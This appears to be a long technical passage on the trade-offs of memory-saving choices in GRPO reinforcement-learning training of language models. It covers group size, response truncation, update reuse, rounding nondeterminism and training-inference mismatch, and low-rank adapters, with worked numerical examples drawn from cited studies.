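Wu and colleagues report that groups of two retained 98.1% of the performance of groups of 16, with 12.5% of the responses and 21% of the training time. If the 98.1% is a ratio of final scores, it includes ability the models had before training. For example, if a model scores 40% before training and 50% after training with groups of 16, retaining 98.1% means a score of about 49%, so the smaller groups lose roughly a tenth of the improvement. They may still be worthwhile, since training takes about a fifth of the time.

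*C-GRPO* (2026) proposes adjusting the number of responses during training and also compares fixed group sizes. On the GSM8K test, scores rose from 52.8% with eight responses to 54.8% with 32 and 55.3% with 128, but these differences are smaller than the uncertainty of a single run, around four points. A separate comparison used three seeds and is more informative. In it, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 86.1 with groups of eight and 88.5 with groups of 32, with reported margins of at most 0.4.

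Other experiments suggest that the benefit of larger groups levels off early, at a point that depends on the task. In *Search-E1* (2026), which trains a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool, reducing the group from five responses to three lowered the score by 0.9 points. Increasing it from five to eight raised the score by 0.1 points and took 46% more time. For models that reason about images, *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a gain of 1.0% from five to eight responses and only 0.2% more at 16. For locating items on a computer screen, *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025) reports averages of 63.4%, 63.3% and 63.5% with groups of four, eight and 32.

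*GuirlVG* (2025) is an exception, reporting that accuracy on a similar screen task dropped substantially when the group size increased from six to eight. The paper attributes the drop to sensitivity to small implementation details. Chance differences between runs could also explain it, since the theory does not predict a sharp drop between those sizes.

### Equal steps or equal time

The best group size can depend on whether runs are compared after the same number of prompts or the same amount of computation. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) tested groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32 on 7-billion-parameter models. Groups of 32 had the lowest test loss after the same number of prompts, but when computation was held equal, small groups were better at low budgets and large groups at high ones. Someone with one GPU for one day could therefore choose the wrong group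 size by copying the best one from a comparison at equal numbers of prompts.

This seems to conflict with *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which derives a best group size that depends on the data and the model architecture but not on the training budget. The two results may concern different trade-offs. In the theory, the total number of responses is fixed, so larger groups mean fewer prompts, while in the scaling experiments a larger group also increased the compute needed for each update.

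*Prism-GRPO* (2026), a study of robot control, varies group size while keeping 512 responses in every update, so groups of eight come from 64 prompts and groups of 32 come from 16. The paper's method recovers a learning signal from groups whose responses all succeed or all fail. It helped most with groups of eight and made almost no difference with groups of 32, which less often have uniform outcomes.

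When a memory saving slows training, comparing runs after equal numbers of updates tests whether it changed what the model learned per update, while comparing them after equal time tests whether it was worth using on that hardware. The equal-time comparison requires runs planned for that length. The slower laboratory in the earlier example couldn't stop a 3,000-step run at step 2,400, because the learning rate would still be at 20% of its initial value instead of zero.

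### Shorter responses

Limiting response length reduces the memory needed for the key-value cache and activations. But if the model reaches the limit before it gives its final answer, the checking program usually finds no answer and awards zero. Training can then favor a less accurate way of solving a problem. Suppose that long solutions are correct 60% of the time and short ones 40%. If the limit cuts off two-thirds of the long solutions, regardless of whether they are correct, only 20% of them earn a reward, compared with 40% of the short ones, so the update makes short solutions more probable.

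The penalty applies to every token of the truncated response, including sound reasoning before the cut. When the loss averages over all tokens, such a response has more total weight than a shorter one with the same advantage. Truncation can also create more groups without a gradient. If it lowers the rate of rewarded responses from 40% to 20%, the share of such groups at $G=8$ rises from under 2% to 17%.

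The same cap on response length can affect one model much more than another. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, responses from Llama-3.2-1B grew from about 700 tokens to more than 1,200, well below the cap of 3,584. DeepScaleR had already undergone reinforcement learning with longer responses. Its responses initially averaged about 3,150 tokens, so many were probably near or over the cap. Khan and colleagues suggest that the limited token budget may have taught DeepScaleR to be concise, but they don't test this. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 28.9% to 40.0%. If the benchmark evaluation used a similar cap, part of that gain could come from more responses finishing within it.

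TRL limits responses to 256 tokens by default, a quarter of the limit in DeepSeek's original GRPO run. The library can also leave truncated responses out of the loss. This option is off by default, although Hugging Face notes that the DAPO paper recommends it for stability. Excluding truncated responses stops the update from making them less likely, but solutions that exceed the limit still can't receive a positive advantage.

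Truncated responses could also still affect the others through the group's mean. Take a group with one correct response, one wrong response and two truncated ones. If the truncated responses count as zeros in the mean, the complete responses get advantages of 1.73 and −0.58. If the software leaves them out of the mean, the advantages are 1 and −1. TRL documents the option's effect only on the loss. The trainer logs the share of responses that were truncated and the share whose group all received the same reward, so users can see when either becomes large.

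### One update or several from the same responses

In TRL, a small change of settings can turn gradient accumulation into several separate updates on the same micro-batches. The following cases assume one GPU and micro-batches of eight responses:

| TRL settings | Responses sampled at a time | Updates before new sampling | Responses in each update |
|---|---|---|---|
| `gradient_accumulation_steps=4` | 32 | 1 | 32 |
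| `gradient_accumulation_steps=1`, `steps_per_generation=4` | 32 | 4 | 8 |
| `gradient_accumulation_steps=4`, `num_iterations=4` | 32 | 4 | 32 |

By default, `steps_per_generation` equals `gradient_accumulation_steps` and `num_iterations` is 1, so the model samples new responses after every update. If someone sets `steps_per_generation` to 4 and later reduces `gradient_accumulation_steps` to 1, each set of samples produces four updates, even though the sampling and the micro-batches look the same.

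Only the first of these four updates is on-policy. By the fourth, the weights that generated the responses are three updates old. If the first three updates raise the probability of a token in a good response from 0.20 to 0.25, the ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is 1.25, and clipping at 1.2 removes that token from the fourth update. The ratio corrects for the change in the current token's probability, but not for any change in the probability of the tokens before it.

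DeepSeek's formulation of GRPO allows several updates per set of samples, which saves time when sampling is slow. But if the reference run made one update per set, making several because memory is limited changes the training schedule. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, the policy may change little over four updates. Logging how many tokens reach the clipping limit is one way to check this.

Comparing the runs after the same number of updates is particularly misleading here. In 1,000 updates, the run with one update per set trains on 32,000 new responses, while each of the other two trains on 8,000.

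Reusing prompts is different from reusing old responses, because the model can write new responses each time. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* kept the total amount of training fixed and repeated smaller sets of prompts. Performance did not drop significantly with up to 25 repetitions, but the model clearly overfit with 100. These results don't show that a run can safely reuse old responses 25 times.

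### Smaller batches and Adam's averages

A developer can also drop gradient accumulation and update after every small batch. Adam's settings then need rechecking, because its running averages decay once per update, however much data the update contains. With TRL's default of $\beta_2=0.999$, a gradient's contribution to the average of squared gradients halves every 693 updates ($\beta_2^{693}\approx 1/2$). That is about 44,000 responses at 64 per update but only about 5,500 at eight, so the average becomes noisier with the smaller batch.

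*Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* proposes keeping the half-life constant in terms of data. When the batch size changes from $B$ to $B^*$, the new decay rate is

$$\beta_2^*=\beta_2^{\,B^*/B}$$

In the example, $\beta_2$ would rise from 0.999 to 0.999875. In the paper's experiments, $\beta_1=0.9$ worked well at all batch sizes. The best learning rate rose by a factor of about three between batches of 1 and 1,024 sequences, whereas the common rule of scaling it with the square root of the batch size predicts a factor of 32.

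The evidence on small batches comes from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. In detailed searches with a 30-million-parameter model, covering batches of 1 to 4,096 sequences, small batches did as well as large ones or better and were less sensitive to badly chosen settings. With 1.3 billion parameters, Adam with one sequence per batch beat a standard configuration with 512, but the researchers had taken the standard configuration's settings from earlier work without tuning them. With 124 million parameters and tuned learning rates, the two batch sizes performed equally well. In supervised fine-tuning of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on mathematics problems, Adam could use a batch of one instead of 16 once $\beta_2$ was raised from 0.95 to 0.997.

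GRPO may tolerate small batches less well than supervised training does. Nearly every token in supervised training provides a gradient, but a whole GRPO group can provide none. If each update used one group of eight responses and the prompts had the Big-Math solve rates, 44% of updates would have a gradient of zero. Adam would still move the weights in those updates, because its average of earlier gradients wouldn't be zero.

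A batch can contain many tokens but very few prompts. The paper recommends the smallest batch that keeps the hardware busy, which can be as little as a few thousand tokens on one device. A single group of eight 1,024-token responses exceeds 8,000 tokens, but it provides comparisons between right and wrong answers for only one prompt.

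## How rounding and summation order change runs that are equal on paper

Two runs can follow the same schedule, use only exact methods, and still end with different weights because the software rounds at different points. In the earlier BF16 example, 256 + 1 + 1 came to 256 or 258, depending on the order. The error can be larger in longer sums. If software adds 300 ones in BF16, one at a time, the total stops at 256. GPU programs therefore usually add in FP32 and round only the result, which makes the errors much smaller but doesn't remove them. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and others, Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) gives an example in Python, which keeps about 16 digits, where adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals.

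### Repeated runs and changed batch sizes

A common explanation for varying results is that a GPU's cores work in parallel. When several cores add to the same total, the hardware can take their contributions in whatever order they finish (an atomic addition), so the same program can give different bits on two runs with identical inputs.

According to Thinking Machines Lab, this rarely happens in the forward pass of a language model, which normally contains no atomic additions. In their example, multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gives the same bits every time. The main exception in training is the backward pass of FlashAttention, a widely used way to compute attention. One common version of that backward pass avoids atomic additions but does 40% more arithmetic.

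A program that gives the same bits every time it runs on the same batch can still give different bits when the batch size changes. Suppose a GPU with 100 cores has to add up the numbers in each of 500 rows. Each core can take whole rows and add them from left to right. With only four rows, this would leave 96 cores idle, so the software splits each row into pieces, adds the pieces on separate cores, and then combines the partial sums. The order of additions within a row therefore depends on how many other rows are in the batch. A kernel, the GPU program for one operation, is batch-invariant if this order never depends on the batch size, but most matrix-multiplication kernels are not batch-invariant.

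Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by giving a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, always choosing the most probable token. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

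### Which memory savings change the bits

Gradient accumulation, chunked losses and StreamBP all split sums into parts. The smaller micro-batches in gradient accumulation can also make the software use different kernels. During sampling, a smaller key-value cache limits how many responses the engine can generate at once, which changes the engine's batch size even if the number of responses per prompt stays the same.

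Splitting each matrix multiplication among several GPUs saves memory on each GPU, but it also splits the sums into partial sums that must be added together. With two GPUs, the order of addition doesn't matter because $a+b$ always equals $b+a$, so repeated runs can give identical results. With four GPUs, the order can change the rounded result. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* describes kernels that add partial sums in the same tree-shaped order for any number of GPUs.

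Checkpointing and copying data to the CPU keep the summation order, but people often use the memory they save to process larger micro-batches, which can change the bits of the result.

Even repeated runs can differ when they use low-rank adapters. In vLLM, one step of the adapter computation uses atomic additions, whose order can vary from run to run. According to the manual page *Batch Invariance*, vLLM's batch-invariant mode replaces them with eight partial sums that it adds in a fixed order.

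A test of whether checkpointing preserves every bit should begin with two identical runs without checkpointing. If those runs differ because FlashAttention's backward pass is nondeterministic, a difference between runs with and without checkpointing isn't evidence that checkpointing changed the result.

### The price of a fixed order

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they can't adapt to the amount of work. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, an 8-billion-parameter model generated 1,000 sequences of about 100 tokens in 26 seconds with vLLM's default kernels. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and a better attention kernel reduced this to 42 seconds.

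LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports a smaller slowdown for SGLang, another sampling engine. With its two faster attention kernels, the slowdown averaged 34% and ranged from 24% to 46% depending on the length of the texts. SGLang can also reproduce random samples. It computes the random numbers from a seed with a fixed formula, so the same input and seed always give the same token.

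LMSYS then ran GRPO twice on Qwen3-8B and got identical training curves. This required a deterministic sampling engine, several deterministic settings in the training engine, and an older version of FlashAttention whose backward pass gives the same result every time. LMSYS recommends the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

The slower kernels can themselves force a schedule change. If sampling takes three-quarters of each step, a 34% slowdown in sampling makes the step about a quarter longer, as in the earlier accumulation example.

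A reproducible run can still have a training-inference mismatch, because the training and inference engines can disagree in the same way, bit for bit, each time. Removing the mismatch requires both engines to do the same arithmetic. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes how this was done for vLLM and TorchTitan, a training library from the PyTorch developers. The work involved checking every kernel call in both programs, using vLLM's forward kernels in the trainer, and writing backward passes for them. In a 100-step comparison on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, vLLM reports a higher reward with matching arithmetic, but a single comparison can't show how much of that gain was due to chance.

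The first version ran without compilation, which speeds up a model by merging operations. PyTorch's *torch.compile for TorchTitan RL* (2026) reports that compilation and related changes cut generation time from 262 to 5.4 seconds, and that changes to the trainer cut its time from 157 to 17.1 seconds. It also lists bitwise agreement between the two engines among the added features, but these figures don't isolate its effect on speed.

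Other developers are extending the approach. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) specifies every execution detail that affects rounding and applies that specification to vLLM and Megatron, NVIDIA's training library. LMSYS's *Power Up FSDP2 as a Flexible Training Backend for Miles* (2025) makes the trainer use operations consistent with SGLang's. However, vLLM still labels its batch-invariant mode a beta feature.

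### How a mismatch biases the gradient, and how to correct it

Without such matching, the training-inference mismatch remains. Sampling in 8 bits while training in BF16 adds a further difference, and LMSYS's *Unified FP8* (2025) finds that this difference is more severe in larger mixture-of-experts models.

Let $\mu(y)$ be the probability that the sampling engine gives to a whole response $y$, and $\pi(y)$ the probability from the training engine at the same weights. For a fixed advantage $A(y)$, the on-policy gradient is

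$$g=\sum_y \pi(y)\,A(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)$$

But the responses come from the sampling engine, so averaging over them gives a sum weighted by $\mu(y)$ instead. Multiplying and dividing each term by $\mu(y)$ shows how to correct this:

$$g=\sum_y \mu(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,A(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)$$

Each sampled response therefore needs the weight $\pi(y)/\mu(y)$, a correction called importance sampling. Suppose there are only two possible answers. The sampling engine gives each a probability of 0.5, while the training engine gives them 0.4 and 0.6. Out of 1,000 samples, about 500 are the first answer. Weighting each of these by 0.8 makes them count as 400, the number the training engine's probabilities imply. The other 500 get a weight of 1.2 and count as 600.

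A response's weight is the product of one ratio per token, so it can become extreme when the response is long. Ke and colleagues measured an average log-probability difference of only 0.00065 per token in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but its responses averaged about 5,600 tokens, so the difference added up to 3.65 over a whole response. A typical response would then get a weight of $e^{-3.65}$, or about 0.03. Since the weights have to average 1, a few responses would get very large weights, and the update would depend almost entirely on them.

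Truncated importance sampling avoids this by using a separate ratio for each token and capping it. For token $t$ of response $i$, let

$$k_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_{i,t}(\theta_{\text{old}})}{\mu_{i,t}(\theta_{\text{old}})}$$

where both probabilities depend on the preceding tokens. With the notation from GRPO, the corrected gradient is

$$g=\sum_{i,t}\frac{\min(k_{i,t},\,C)}{G\,n_i}\,\nabla\min\big[\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big]$$

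The ratio $k$ compares the two engines at the same weights, while $\rho$ compares new weights with old ones in the training engine. The software treats $\min(k,C)$ as a constant when it computes the gradient.

This correction is approximate because a ratio for one token doesn't account for mismatch in the text before it, and the cap removes part of the correction where the engines disagree most. If the sampling engine gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the training engine gives it 0.01, the token appears a tenth as often as it should and needs a weight of 10. With $C=2$, its weight is only 2, but the cap prevents one rare token from dominating the update. A related method, masking, drops tokens or responses whose ratio exceeds the limit.

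Thinking Machines Lab compared three versions of a reinforcement-learning run on mathematics problems. Without a correction, the reward collapsed partway through, and the mismatch between the two engines spiked at about the same time, around step 318. Training remained stable with importance weighting, and also with no correction when the two engines' results matched bit for bit.

The cap can also do harm. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small mixture-of-experts model with several caps. The average score on five mathematics tests was 31.4% with $C=2$ but 8.9% with $C=1.13$, far below the 28.9% before training. They explain this with the identity

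$$k=p+(1-p)e^{\varepsilon}$$

where $p$ is the training engine's probability for the token and $\varepsilon$ is here the difference between the two engines' log-odds. If $e^{\varepsilon}=2$, the ratio is 1.9 for a token with $p=0.1$ but only 1.01 for one with $p=0.99$. A fixed cap therefore mostly affects improbable tokens. Their alternative caps $k$ at $1+\lambda(1-p)$, which is stricter for probable tokens, and had the highest average score on all three models they tested.

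### A collapse that depended on where the software rounded

Ke and colleagues left the mismatch uncorrected and asked which part of it causes collapse, starting with compilation. Uncompiled ("eager") code usually runs operations one by one and stores each result in BF16, while compiled code can merge operations and keep intermediate results in FP32. For example, adding 1 to 256 and then subtracting 256 gives 0 if the sum is stored in BF16, but 1 if it stays in FP32.

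Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model remained stable when the sampling engine and the trainer were both compiled or both eager. In the two mixed combinations, accuracy improved at first and then collapsed. With an eager trainer, switching the sampling engine from compiled to eager was enough to stabilize training, although it did not make the trainer's calculations more precise. This suggests that agreement between the engines mattered more than precision in the trainer.

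They then found three regions of the network where compilation rounds operations differently. One calculates rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which encode a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers in the vectors that attention compares. In the next experiment, they kept the intermediate results of this calculation in FP32 on the training side and rounded only its output to BF16.

With the default BF16 set-up, training collapsed on all four Qwen-family models that Ke and colleagues tried. The RoPE change alone prevented the collapse on all four, and again on the 1.5-billion-parameter model with a second dataset. If the change had no effect and the runs were independent, then given one collapse in each of these five comparisons, the chance that it would always be the default run is 1 in 32. This is good evidence, though they report no repeated seeds and tested only mathematics problems.

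The average mismatch hardly explains the result. For three of the models, they measured it on fixed responses before training:

| Model | Default mismatch per token (×10⁻⁴) | With the RoPE change (×10⁻⁴) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6.54 | 5.10 | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 7.45 | 7.19 | 3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 3.76 | 3.42 | 9% |

Most of the disagreement remained in the stable runs. Ke and colleagues suggest that errors in some parts of the network affect the updates more than errors in other parts, but they don't test this. More precision doesn't always reduce the mismatch. Using FP32 only in the activation function, another of the three regions, slightly increased it in two of the models. The RoPE change made the forward and backward passes 1% to 2% slower and did not increase peak memory.

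### FP16 and the learning rate as rival explanations

*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead attributes the mismatch to the number format. Neighboring FP16 numbers are an eighth as far apart as BF16 numbers of the same size, so small differences between the training and inference engines cause smaller rounding errors. Switching to FP16 doesn't need more memory, but its smaller range can turn tiny gradients into zero. To prevent this, the software has to multiply the loss by a large factor before the backward pass and divide the gradients by the same factor afterwards.

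The test used 1,460 mathematics problems that the initial model solved between 20% and 80% of the time. A reliable algorithm should reach nearly 100% on these. GRPO in BF16 peaked at 73% in one library and 84% in another before collapsing. With FP16 for both training and sampling, training accuracy reached about 99%. Training in BF16 and sampling in FP32 was also stable, but sampling took nearly three times as long. In a separate test with low-rank adapters, BF16 training collapsed after about 600 steps, while FP16 training remained stable.

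Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, got a different result with Qwen3-4B-Base. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, training collapsed after about 300 steps in BF16, and an FP16 run collapsed in a similar way. Reducing the rate to $10^{-7}$ suppressed the mismatch. They conclude that the mismatch grows as training moves the weights into regions where small numerical errors have larger effects, and so isn't a fixed property of the software. They don't verify this explanation directly.

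They also derive a bound on the gradient error. If the engines' next-token distributions differ by at most $\Delta$, their distributions of the text up to token $t$ can differ by an amount proportional to $t\Delta$. Adding these differences over a response of $T$ tokens gives a bound proportional to $\Delta T^2$. In their runs, the average response grew from about 1,000 tokens to over 3,000 around step 100, which increases the bound about ninefold, though the actual error may have grown much less.

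The remedy uses this growth in length as a warning. The learning rate stays constant at first and then halves at regular intervals, down to a tenth of its initial value. The interval is about 1.8 times the number of steps before the growth begins. For the 4-billion-parameter model, intervals of 125 and 204 steps prevented collapse, but an interval of 250 steps only delayed it.

A smaller learning rate helps with gradient noise because halving it roughly halves the progress per step but cuts the damage from noise to a quarter. It doesn't correct a consistent bias in the gradient's direction, because the bias's effect shrinks only as much as the progress does.

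The learning-rate results are compatible with those of Ke and colleagues, who kept the learning rate constant and prevented collapse by changing only the rounding. Collapse may require both a harmful mismatch and updates large enough to make it worse. The results for FP16 and importance sampling are harder to reconcile. Qi and colleagues found that capping each token's ratio only delayed collapse, while in initial tests by Zhang and colleagues, capping was the only correction that prevented collapse. The studies used different models and data, and neither reports repeated seeds, so it isn't clear when each remedy works.

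None of these experiments shows that checkpointing or gradient accumulation can cause collapse, because they changed the engines, the number format, the correction or the learning rate, but never turned a memory saving on or off while keeping everything else fixed. A developer could adapt Ke and colleagues' method to test this by keeping a set of sampled responses fixed, recomputing their probabilities with each micro-batch size, and comparing the mismatch. A small change in the average mismatch wouldn't prove that accumulation is safe, though, since in one of their models, training that stayed stable had an average mismatch only 3% lower than training that collapsed. A full test would also need training runs with several seeds.

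### When a numerical difference matters

Judging a memory saving by the spread between runs with different random seeds requires measurements of that spread. Yu and colleagues provide such figures for three mixture-of-experts models, each trained three times on school mathematics problems. The table shows the average score on five mathematics tests, with the standard deviation between seeds:

| Model | Before training | No correction | FP16 | Token ratios capped at 2 |
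|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 28.9 | 31.0 ± 0.2 | 31.0 ± 0.4 | 31.4 ± 2.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 35.2 | 35.8 ± 1.1 | 36.1 ± 0.6 | 36.0 ± 0.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 67.8 | 68.3 ± 0.3 | 68.5 ± 0.3 | 69.1 ± 0.3 |

FP16 raised the average by 0.3 points or less, which is within the variation between seeds. But these runs are a weak test of whether FP16 protects against collapse, because the uncorrected runs still scored above the starting model on average. Uncorrected training also improved two of the models by only about half a point.

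The spread determines how large an effect an experiment can detect. If two set-ups each have a standard deviation of $s$ and $n$ seeds, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

$$s\sqrt{2/n}$$

With three seeds per group, two means must differ by about 2.8 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level in a standard t-test. That is 0.7 points if $s=0.3$ and 2.5 points if $s=1.1$. These limits are rough because standard deviations estimated from three runs are uncertain. Scores on a single benchmark also vary more than averages across benchmarks. On SVAMP, one of the five benchmarks, the standard deviation without correction was between 1.2 and 2.9 points.

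By this standard, the cap that Yu and colleagues proposed clearly helped the first model, raising its average by 3.8 points over no correction. The 1.3-point gain on DeepSeek-V2-Lite could be due to chance. A change can also affect reliability without moving the average much. Capping the ratios at 2 raised the first model's average by 0.4 points, but the standard deviation was about ten times as large as without capping.

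A collapse is easier to detect because it lowers the score by far more than a few points. Even then, one collapsed run and one stable run don't show how often each set-up fails. Detecting a small drop takes many more runs. For an 80% chance of detecting a half-point drop, an experiment needs about seven runs of each set-up if the standard deviation across runs is 0.3 points, and about 64 if it is one point.

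## Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the model's own weights, which removes most of the gradients, master weights and Adam averages from the 112 GB budget. Its updates differ from those of full training from the first step, and this difference is deliberate, unlike the changes caused by rounding.

### How an adapter changes the update

A language model consists mostly of weight matrices. For a matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, LoRA uses

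$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The rank $r$ is a small number such as 16, and $\alpha$ is a constant, often 32. ($A$ and $G$ stand for matrices here, not for GRPO's advantages and group size.) The software fills $A$ with small random numbers and $B$ with zeros. $BA$ is therefore zero at the start, and the first responses come from the same policy as in the reference run.

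Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $W'$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial B}=\frac{\alpha}{r}\,GA^{\top},\qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial A}=\frac{\alpha}{r}\,B^{\top}G$$

Since $B$ is zero, the second gradient is zero and $A$ doesn't move. Plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes $B$ to $-\eta(\alpha/r)GA^{\top}$. Multiplying this by $(\alpha/r)A$ gives the change in the weights, next to the change in full training:

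$$\Delta W_{\text{LoRA}}=-\eta\left(\frac{\alpha}{r}\right)^2G\,(A^{\top}A),\qquad \Delta W_{\text{full}}=-\eta\,G$$

Suppose $W$ has only two weights, the gradient is $(3,-1)$, $\alpha=r=1$ and $A=(1,1)$. Full training lowers the first weight by $3\eta$ and raises the second by $\eta$. With this $A$, LoRA can only change both weights by the same amount. It lowers both by $2\eta$, which moves the second weight in the wrong direction. The loss still falls, but by about $4\eta$ instead of $10\eta$.

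For a weight matrix with 4,096 columns, a rank-16 adapter keeps only the part of each gradient row that lies in a 16-dimensional space set by the random numbers in $A$. A higher rank enlarges this space but doesn't make the adapter equivalent to full fine-tuning. Even at $r=k$, where $BA$ can represent any change to the weights, $A^{\top}A$ is not a multiple of the identity matrix. For a large random square $A$, the eigenvalues of $A^{\top}A$ range from nearly zero to four times their average, so the weights move quickly in some directions and hardly at all in others.

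A special choice of $A$ could fix this for the first step of plain gradient descent. Later steps would still differ, because once $B$ is no longer zero the change becomes

$$\Delta W=-\eta\left(\frac{\alpha}{r}\right)^2\left(GA^{\top}A+BB^{\top}G\right)+\eta^2\left(\frac{\alpha}{r}\right)^3GA^{\top}B^{\top}G$$

Adam adds another difference from full fine-tuning because it rescales the steps of the entries of $A$ and $B$, not those of $W$. LoRA is therefore approximate at every rank.

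### How much memory it saves

An adapter has $r(d+k)$ parameters, compared with $dk$ in the matrix. In a common 7-billion-parameter design with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, adapters on all the matrices in the layers have about 2.6 million parameters per unit of rank. The table's figures are based on 16 bytes for each trained parameter and 14 GB for the frozen BF16 weights.

| Training method | Trained parameters | Memory for trained parameters | Total with frozen weights |
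|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 2.6 million | 0.04 GB | 14.0 GB |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 84 million | 1.3 GB | 15.3 GB |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 671 million | 10.7 GB | 24.7 GB |
| Full training | 7 billion | 112 GB | 112 GB |

Rank-32 adapters save 86% of the fixed memory. The frozen weights take up nearly all of the rest, and many people also quantize them. Activation memory shrinks much less, because the software still has to store or recompute the layer's input to calculate the gradient of $A$.

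*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) cites a reduction in memory from 1.2 TB to 350 GB when low-rank adapters (LoRA) are used to train GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. For *RL Learning with LoRA*, kalomaze trained a 4-billion-parameter model on one H100 while a second GPU generated responses. LoRA fit four 4,096-token sequences per micro-batch, compared with one for full training.

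LoRA also reduces arithmetic. For a square matrix of width $N$, full training takes $3N^2$ multiplications per token: $N^2$ in the forward pass, $N^2$ to pass the gradient back, and $N^2$ to compute the gradient of the weights. LoRA skips the weight gradient and adds $6Nr$ multiplications for the small matrices, for a total of $2N^2+6Nr$. At width 4,096 and rank 32, that is 68% of the full amount. Sampling takes as long as before, so the whole GRPO step speeds up by less.

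### Why a small adapter might be enough

The strongest case for LoRA in reinforcement learning comes from Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, which John Schulman and others published in September 2025. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH. They preferred Llama because Qwen models were pretrained on data that improves their mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds. Their algorithm resembled GRPO but didn't divide advantages by the standard deviation. They trained with full fine-tuning and with LoRA at several ranks, tried a range of learning rates for each, and compared the best results.

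LoRA reached the same peak reward as full training, even at rank 1, and worked well over a wider range of learning rates. Thinking Machines Lab then trained Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepMath, a larger and generally harder set, with responses of up to 8,192 tokens. At the best learning rate for each setting, the learning curves were nearly identical for all ranks and full training. AIME scores and the growth in response length were also similar. The lab adds that the results match only within the precision that noisy reinforcement learning allows. Given the spread between seeds, a difference of half a point could easily go unnoticed.

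They had expected this from an argument about information. In a policy-gradient update, each response contributes its advantage times the gradient of its log-probability. That gradient doesn't depend on the reward, so only the advantage carries information about which answers are good. If the reward only marks answers right or wrong, this is at most one bit per response. It is less when the outcome is predictable, about 0.72 bits if the model is right 20% of the time and zero if it is always wrong. The MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 responses each, so it supplied at most about 320,000 bits, compared with about 3 million parameters in a rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter model.

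This shows that a small adapter can hold the information, but not that training will find good values for it. A single bit of instruction might also require changing many weights. Thinking Machines Lab acknowledges that enough capacity doesn't guarantee equally fast learning.

A LoRA adapter can have enough capacity for the training data and still do worse than full training. In a supervised experiment, *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 2,700 conversations about insurance claims and had another model grade the results. LoRA trailed full training by an average of 2.17 points on the grader's scale at rank 32 and 1.93 at rank 128. A rank-128 adapter for this model has about 350 million parameters. Thinking Machines Lab uses a rule of thumb of roughly one bit per token of text, by which the whole dataset would contain only 27 million bits even if each conversation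 were 10,000 tokens long, so lack of capacity doesn't explain the result. The cause could be a poorly chosen learning rate or the way LoRA restricts the path of training.

### All layers and a higher learning rate

The equivalence has two practical conditions. The first is that all the matrices get adapters, including those in the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a model's parameters. Hu and colleagues, who introduced LoRA in 2021, adapted only the attention matrices. In the MATH experiment, attention-only adapters did worse than adapters on the feed-forward layers alone. Extra rank doesn't make up for the missing layers. In a supervised test, attention-only adapters with 0.25 billion parameters did worse than feed-forward adapters with 0.24 billion.

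The second condition is a learning rate about ten times that of full training. Thinking Machines Lab found this ratio in both supervised and reinforcement learning, and a fit to 14 models in supervised training gave 9.8. Nobody has a good explanation for it. A simple derivation predicts the model's width divided by $2\alpha$, or 64 for a width of 4,096 and $\alpha=32$. Runs of fewer than about 100 steps may need a ratio closer to 15, because $B$ starts at zero and the adapter has little effect until $B$ grows.

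A developer who adds an adapter to an existing configuration and keeps the learning rate at $10^{-6}$ may therefore conclude that LoRA learns poorly when the learning rate is just too low. The same mistake can occur in published comparisons. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, trained 400-million-parameter models to recognize unsafe prompts, with up to 15 seeds per setting. At conventional learning rates, full training outperformed LoRA by two to three percentage points. When they used the same search to choose both learning rates for one of the two architectures, the methods were equivalent within a margin fixed in advance. The task was supervised classification, but few reinforcement-learning studies control the comparison as carefully.

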